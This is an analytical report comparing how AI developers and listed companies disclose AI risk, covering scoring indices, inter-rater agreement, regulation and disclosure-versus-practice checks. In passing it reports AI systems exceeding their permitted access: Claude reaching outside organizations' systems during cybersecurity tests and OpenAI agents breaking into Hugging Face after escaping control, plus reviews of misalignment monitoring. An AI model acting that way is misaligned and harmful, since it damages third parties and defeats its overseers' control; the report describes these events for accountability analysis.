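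A third possibility is that companies mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they have noticed it. General statements about AI, which describe no risk, use or supplier, appeared in 56.1% of the British reports in 2025, more than any other type of mention. Copying probably makes this worse, because wording that many companies can share is unlikely to describe what any one of them does. A director at one of the four biggest accounting firms said in the study of 144 lawsuits that his firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors to help clients draft their own.

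Finally, companies may choose to be vague because detail can invite lawsuits or help competitors. The court rulings support this, as does Hope and colleagues' finding that companies that spend heavily on research, and so have more secrets to protect, write less specific risk factors. However, all this evidence comes from American filings that mostly predate the AI boom. UK companies write mainly for a different legal system and are still vague, so American lawsuits can't be the only cause.

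The evidence for habit and legal caution is stronger than for the other two explanations, though none of it comes from direct tests of AI passages. Regulators can wait if boards only need time, but if companies are vague on purpose, more detail will probably come only when someone requires it.

A new British rule may provide some evidence. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The first full-year declarations are due in 2027. The rule doesn't mention AI or require specific risk factors, and it doesn't apply to AIM companies. But a board that considers AI an important risk will need to know which AI controls it has before it can declare that they worked. It will then find it harder to justify leaving them out of the annual report.

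## Comparing companies fairly

AI developers' disclosures vary far more in form than annual reports do, so rankings of developers depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Both results can be right, because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only what each company commits to in its safety framework, and Meta's describes threat scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail. AI Lab Watch lists actions that would make AI safer and uses public information to judge which ones a company is taking. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% in one of its categories, planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. The first score is more useful for finding out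 what Meta has promised, while the second gives a broader picture of its safety work.

### What to hold constant

Before comparing two disclosures, a reader should check that they match in document type, date and version, and that the companies have the same role in AI. The reader should also apply the same rule to both companies for evidence found outside the disclosures.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company had made public, including model cards and research papers. It later narrowed the evidence to safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and could score better on volume alone. Raters still have to decide which document counts as the framework. For example, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

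Scores can change within a few months, so their dates matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (July 2025) gave Meta 33% and Google DeepMind 17% for how they identify risks. The later study by Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 23% and Google DeepMind 22%. Google DeepMind revised its framework during that study, which may explain its gain. Meta's ten-point drop may have a different cause, since the researchers also rechecked other companies' scores whenever one framework changed. The institute lists SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026, so the 21% and 20% may no longer be the latest figures.

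A company's role affects what it can disclose and who wants to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models. The four that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers may demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. A bank that buys its model from one of these developers can't describe the training data, so it shouldn't lose points for leaving that out. If 5 of 20 questions don't apply to the bank and it answers 12 of the other 15 well, a fair score is 80% (12 out of 15) rather than 60% (12 out of 20). The scorer should decide which questions apply, because the bank could use that choice to avoid awkward ones.

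The rule for outside evidence is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose one company describes its incident plan only in a blog post. A reader who finds and counts that post has to search just as hard for a competitor's plan. Even specialists find it difficult to search thoroughly. When Wan and colleagues compared their searches with an AI agent's, the human team had missed relevant information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the agent had missed information on an average of eight. A low score can therefore reflect a poor search, especially if the company publishes in a language the scorer doesn't read.

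### How weights decide a close ranking

After settling on the evidence, scorers still have to decide how much weight to give each part. SaferAI weighted the parts equally, which put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | Meta, by 1 point |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | Meta, by 6 points |
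| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | Google DeepMind, by 7 points |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% | Meta, by 3 points |

Someone who doubts that governance can be judged from a document might leave it out. Someone worried mainly about stolen or misused models might count risk treatment, which covers the safeguards, twice. Meta's average would then be:

(23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0%

| Weighting | Meta | Google DeepMind | Result |
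|---|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions equal | 21.3% | 20.5% | Meta leads |
| Governance left out | 23.3% | 23.3% | Tie |
| Risk treatment counted twice | 21.0% | 21.8% | Google DeepMind leads |

All three weightings are reasonable. The two frameworks swap ranks once the weight on risk treatment rises from 25% to about 32%, so the data don't support calling either framework better overall.

Readers can quickly test whether a ranking depends on the weights by checking whether one company outscores the other on every dimension. OpenAI scored higher than both Meta and Google DeepMind on all four, so it stays ahead of them under any weighting. Anthropic's first place is much less secure. It beat OpenAI by one point overall, scoring higher on treatment and governance but lower on the other two dimensions. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about three points.

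### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than safety frameworks. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

The institute's staff gather evidence from company policies, model cards, research papers, interviews with executives, news reports and safety benchmarks. They also survey each company, and five of the nine answered this time (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). Staff arrange the evidence by indicator for the seven experts. Each expert grades the domains they know best against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

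| Company | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

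The overall grade is a poor measure of disclosure because it gives as much weight to benchmark results and real incidents as to the quality of a safety framework. The numerical scores are also more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute prints OpenAI's grade as C in the table but C+ in one sentence.

The institute ranked Google DeepMind's safety framework just above Meta's. SaferAI had ranked them in the opposite order, even though the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The experts praised Meta's threat scenarios but faulted its coverage of chemical and biological risks and its undisclosed thresholds. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to RAND's levels. Both companies had updated their frameworks since SaferAI scored them, so outsiders can't tell whether the order changed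 because of the updates, the graders or their weights.

Changes between editions are hard to interpret for similar reasons. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. By the summer edition, the institute had added indicators for major safety incidents and military use, a new expert had joined the panel, and xAI had, for the first time, not returned the survey. xAI's conduct may also have been worse, and the experts criticized it over reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors. But the earlier edition had no incidents indicator, so the two placings don't measure quite the same thing.

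An index can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. This is sensible, but other companies may have the same weakness and avoid criticism by not disclosing it. Scorers can reduce this problem by deducting at least as many points for silence as for an unflattering answer.

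### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues, a team led from Stanford and other universities, use a simpler scoring system. Their index gives one point for each "yes" on 100 yes-or-no indicators about a developer's most important model, such as whether the company discloses its risk thresholds or the amount of computing used in training. For the latest edition, apparently that of December 2025, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared reports for six others from public sources. Every company then saw its initial scores and could submit corrections or new information.

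The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Google scored higher than Meta on this index too, 41 to about 30, though the index covers many topics unrelated to safety.

The individual indicators are more useful than the totals for judging whether disclosures are operational. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their model. Five explained which risk each safeguard addresses, and three published evidence of how well the safeguards work. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

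The index also has an unusual rule that gives a developer a point for explaining that it lacks a figure and naming whoever holds it. The developer Writer scored 100% on usage data, even though no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Writer and IBM explained that they don't get this information from the businesses that use their models. The rule is fair to companies in that position, but a reader who sees only "100%" would expect the company to have published numbers.

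The average fell from 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The two averages are weak evidence for this, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers also made some indicators stricter, scored a different group of companies and received half as many company reports. Some companies stopped publishing particular facts, which is better evidence of decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but it didn't in 2025.

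### Would another reader give the same score?

Two careful people can apply the same rubric to the same text and disagree. Inter-rater agreement is easiest to report as a percentage, but a percentage can make a rubric look more reliable than it is. If few companies meet a criterion, two readers will agree most of the time just by answering "no".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two readers check 100 disclosures for a measurable threshold:

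| | Reader B finds one | Reader B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A finds one** | 10 | 10 |
| **Reader A finds none** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each reader says "yes" 20% of the time, so they would both say "yes" by chance in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "no" in 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieved:

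(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

That is a mediocre result because, as the table shows, the readers agreed on only ten of the 30 disclosures in which at least one of them found a threshold. If each reader had said "yes" half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Of the AI disclosure studies discussed so far, Saeri and colleagues report kappa, while Wan and colleagues report only percentage agreement. In the Wan study, two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4%. The average score before companies replied was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers said "yes" about that often, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.75, which is good. However, both scorers worked from the same collected information, so this figure leaves out any disagreement that separate searches would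 have caused.

Neither SaferAI nor Jaworski and Sutton had two people score the same texts independently, but the Future of Life Institute already has the grades it needs to calculate how much its experts agree. It could publish the spread of grades for each domain without naming the experts, so readers would know whether a C- came from general agreement or from a B and an F.

For scales with many steps, a scorer should use weighted kappa, because ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as seriously as one between 0% and 100%.

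### The Hiroshima reporting form

Companies would be easier to compare if they all answered the same questions in the same format. The voluntary Hiroshima AI Process form is meant to make that happen. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, launched the form in February 2025 and publishes the answers. The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, on subjects from risk identification to incident management.

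*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organizations had submitted by late November 2025, though the OECD counts 25 in the first round. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later change or delete.

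Many of the questions asked whether an organization does something, but not how. Companies tended to reply, for example, that they had a privacy policy, and wrote little about what it involved. Most organizations also didn't separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. That makes it very hard to tell operational statements from aspirational ones, because "we test our models with outside experts" could describe work a company has already done or work it hopes to do.

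OECD (2026) announced a more structured second version on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, which should prevent much of the confusion about roles. By the launch, more than 50 organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, had pledged to use it. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next review.

The new form still doesn't ask which mitigation addresses which risk, so two banks that test their models every quarter could give identical answers even if one tests for unfair lending and the other for fraud. Saeri and colleagues also describe the scheme as self-attested and unverified, so a company's answers may look good even if its practices don't match them.

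### Do companies write for the rubric?

Companies that know how they will be scored can write their disclosures to fit the criteria. Stelling and colleagues publish their checklists and suggest improvements for each company on each criterion, so a company could add the missing sentences without changing what its staff do. The researchers acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

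This is a bigger problem for some criteria than others. If a rubric rewards a stated threshold, a company that publishes one gives outsiders something they can check, whatever its motive, but outsiders may gain nothing if any description earns the point. In earlier editions of the transparency index, companies could earn a point for describing a model's capabilities with a phrase as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition gives credit for naming the specific capabilities the company tried to improve in the later stages of training.

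There is reasonably good evidence that scoring gets companies to disclose more, at least when scorers contact them directly. In the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, scores rose by an average of almost ten points after companies replied to their initial results, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of these gains came from clarifications rather than new facts. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with prompting some companies to describe how they protect their models from theft, which eight of the 13 companies now do.

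The AI Safety Index may have had a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort" and advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic had published one. But lawmakers were also writing whistleblower protections into AI rules, so the index may not have been the reason.

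Scoring has limits. Fourteen of the 19 companies that the Stanford-led team contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low place but see little benefit in a high one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause despite the AI Safety Index, according to its 2026 edition. Scoring seems to work better for getting companies to publish missing documents than for holding them to demanding commitments.

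None of this evidence compares scored companies with similar unscored ones, as the British emissions research did with European peers. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate an index's effect from the effects of new laws or customers' demands.

Scorers also face a tradeoff between stopping companies from gaming a rubric and measuring progress. Stelling and colleagues plan to keep their method fixed so that they can track changes over time, but this lets companies write their disclosures to fit it. Wan and colleagues changed most of their indicators and lost much of their ability to compare results with earlier years. A scorer could ease this tradeoff by also applying each new rubric to last year's documents, which companies wrote before they knew the new questions.

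## Checking what was published against what the company did

Anthropic came first in SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks, but in August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". No rubric that scores documents could have caught the gap, because Anthropic would have published the same text whether or not the classifiers worked.

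It is just as easy to underrate a company. One with excellent engineers and cautious lawyers may publish two vague paragraphs and score poorly on every rubric. To check whether a company deserves its score, outsiders need evidence beyond the disclosure itself. They can look for the documents the company promised, watch what it does when a model reaches a threshold, read the findings of evaluators with inside access, and follow investigations and lawsuits.

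### Did the promised document appear?

The easiest check is to list everything a company promised to publish and then look for it. The best-known failure is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues criticize. xAI published a card about six weeks later, on 20 August 2025, the same date as its revised framework. It had a possible defense, since its draft framework may not have applied to Grok 4. But the card was less useful than one published at release, because people had already used the model for six weeks without the company's safety results.

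Wang, Huang and colleagues did this kind of check on a larger scale in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scoring 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

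The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, so those zeros don't show that 11 companies left their models unprotected. Studies of compliance therefore share some of the weakness of document rubrics. They are most reliable when a company promised to publish something, as with the 2024 Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework.

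Anthropic published its second risk report about six months after the first, roughly as its policy required, but a report can be on time and still be wrong. Even with 186 pages to read, outsiders needed help to judge how far they could rely on the report.

### What Anthropic did at its threshold

A threshold lets outsiders compare a company's plan with its behavior. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this filing with earlier ones and with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

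Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement is compatible with the decision, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

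A company has good reason to act on expectations, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already over. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Its warnings to investors changed quickly in the two weeks before the announcement:

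| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one until afterwards, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold; it also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |

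The first version resembles the kind of warning that got Facebook into trouble, which describes something as a possibility after it has happened. Anthropic corrected that version within a week. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety pages could have missed the decision.

For this stage, Anthropic aims to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for misalignment. It wants its own testers to outdo its bug bounty programs, and said in October that they had done so for chemical and biological weapons. It promises to describe its progress in risk reports. The policy's stronger measures are recommendations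 for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Most of these plans are for internal work, so outsiders can check only a few of them. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. Then, on 30 November, news came that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

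Those plans didn't require a pause, and the timing alone doesn't show that the threshold led to the pause. Someone predicting Anthropic's behavior from its policy would have expected more monitoring and more reports, but no pause. A rubric that scores only the documents would also miss that the company did more than they required.

OpenAI's conduct in August was closer to what it had published. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after concluding that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its framework requires sufficient safeguards at that level even during development.

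### What evaluators found with inside access

METR published three reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low or very low but also found problems that a reader of the public text would probably have missed.

The first review, which METR (2026) published in May, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

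The second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that misalignment risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

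The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This comparison directly measures the gap between what the company published and what it did, and the gap was in the direction critics of corporate disclosure would expect.

The third review shows how an accurate sentence can leave a false impression. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic added there that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a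 speed-up of 1.97 from one set of private figures.

A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence was correct on that figure. But most readers wouldn't guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company might already have reached it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because two was also Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed that threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

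A company can also discover incidents it had missed while preparing material for outsiders. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

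According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. The original disclosure of three incidents was probably sincere, so reading its wording more strictly would not have revealed the fourth.

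#### Who controls what evaluators can publish

An evaluator's access helps the public only if the evaluator can report what it finds. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method after the company commented.

Anthropic used its rights much more in November. METR had done a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to internal training data, test scores for unreleased models, and researchers who could explain them, though it didn't ask to try those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers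 speed up. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, which is much better than a silent omission, but readers still had to take its main finding largely on trust. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and they wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow that range without the redacted evidence.

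The terms improved in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team had, and Anthropic had no right to veto the risk analysis they published (春夏冬, 2026, in Japanese).

All of these findings come from Anthropic, which gave evaluators access. They can't show how large the gap between disclosure and practice is at companies that don't give access, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from them that Anthropic's disclosures are worse than those nobody has checked.

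### Can a regulator enforce a published promise?

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Only the attorney general can bring these cases, but other people can compare a framework with the company's behavior and publish their findings.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex against the company's published safety framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, even though the model had triggered that level of risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the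 framework, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

That reply shows why precise wording matters for enforcement. If a sentence can be read two ways, a company can defend itself with the more convenient reading, and a regulator has to prove what the company promised before it can prove that the company broke the promise.

On 16 November 2026, California filed its largest case so far, suing OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

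The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The opening paragraphs don't identify the policies or mention the Preparedness Framework, so it is unclear how much the case depends on OpenAI's formal commitments. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

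If the state wins on this ground, even aspirational statements could have legal consequences. A sentence such as "we test our models in secure environments" would score poorly on most rubrics because it contains no threshold, date or named official. A court could still find it misleading if the environments weren't secure.

The investigation has also produced information that readers could not have learned from OpenAI's policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so even a regulator with subpoena power may struggle to get a full account.

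When California's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement gives California another source of leverage, because a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes but normally can't change a binding agreement without the other side's consent.

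### Evidence from environmental reporting

Researchers have studied the gap between environmental disclosure and conduct for much longer, and they have better data. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), examined 4,750 companies based in 45 countries. They wanted to know whether companies created an impression of openness by reporting their minor environmental impacts and leaving out the major ones. Their measure compares two shares:

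selective disclosure = share of relevant impacts disclosed − share of total damage those impacts cause

If a company reports eight of its ten relevant impacts, but the eight cause only 30% of the damage, its score is:

0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

A company scores zero if it reports the same eight impacts and they cause 80% of the damage. Counting disclosures would give both companies the same score.

The most damaging companies were less selective than others in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger international norms. This is a correlation, but it suggests that companies find it harder to give a flattering account when informed people are watching. The same measure would be useful for AI, where companies often name discrimination as a risk but rarely name dangerous capabilities. However, it would need a credible estimate of how much harm each risk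 causes, and current expert estimates are too rough.

The British emissions-reporting rule provides stronger evidence that disclosure can change behavior. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared listed UK companies with similar European ones before and after the rule took effect in 2013. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross margins didn't suffer.

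The researchers measured this using emissions records from the EU's carbon trading system, where independent verifiers check each plant's figures, so they didn't have to trust the annual reports. AI has nothing comparable. If a law made every developer publish its safety tests and the results improved, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the models had become safer or the companies had chosen easier tests.

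Climate reporting took years to standardize. Saeri and colleagues describe how it began with inconsistent voluntary reports, which researchers collected and compared. An international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and its recommendations later became part of mandatory standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI risk disclosure at the start of the same process. In 2025, an advisory committee to the SEC called American companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent".

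### Does liability produce fewer promises?

Fines for broken promises can make a company keep its promises, but they can also discourage it from making them. Which effect is stronger depends on what the promise is worth to the company, what it costs to keep, and how likely a regulator is to prove a breach.

Suppose a developer promises outside safety tests, and the promise attracts customers and staff. Keeping it would cost the developer $3 million, and a regulator would have a 50% chance of proving a breach. The table shows the developer's expected gain or loss, depending on how much the promise is worth to it and the size of the fine. All figures are invented.

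| Value of the promise | Fine | Promise and keep it | Promise and break it | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 million | −$1 million | +$1.5 million | Break it |
| $2 million | $10 million | −$1 million | −$3 million | Make no promise |
| $4 million | $1 million | +$1 million | +$3.5 million | Break it |
| $4 million | $10 million | +$1 million | −$1 million | Keep it |

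With the small fine, the developer makes the promise and breaks it in both cases. With the large fine, it keeps the promise that is worth more than it costs and doesn't make the other. Outsiders lose the promise in the second row, but the developer wouldn't have kept it anyway.

Vague wording can let a developer escape the penalty for breaking a promise. If the promise is so ambiguous that a regulator has only a 5% chance of proving a breach, the expected cost of a $10 million fine falls to $0.5 million, and breaking the promise becomes profitable again. Vagueness is especially tempting under SB 53, because a large developer has to publish a framework and can't stay silent. The example leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the consciences of its staff, both of which are reasons to keep promises.

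Real companies have behaved in ways that fit the pessimistic prediction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic. Calvin objects that the company gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that it was the first to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

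The timing suggests that SB 53 may have influenced Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The compliance framework appeared in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and the policy without the promise followed in February. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, including competition and the lack of regulation, and its competitors' behavior could have led it to drop the promise without any law. Nobody has yet compared developers covered by the law with similar ones outside it.

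A company that sells shares can also be sued for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers have a reason to add warnings. That may be why Anthropic told investors it had missed an earlier acceleration, and why its threshold decision appeared in a prospectus. Securities law can therefore lead companies to disclose facts that a safety framework doesn't, but it encourages the long, general warnings that fill many annual reports.

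A law that requires specific disclosures from every developer would reduce the incentive to promise less than competitors do. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but called for the law to go further in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives could be real. The emissions evidence suggests that a common requirement can work even if companies support it for selfish reasons, provided that an independent party can measure the result.
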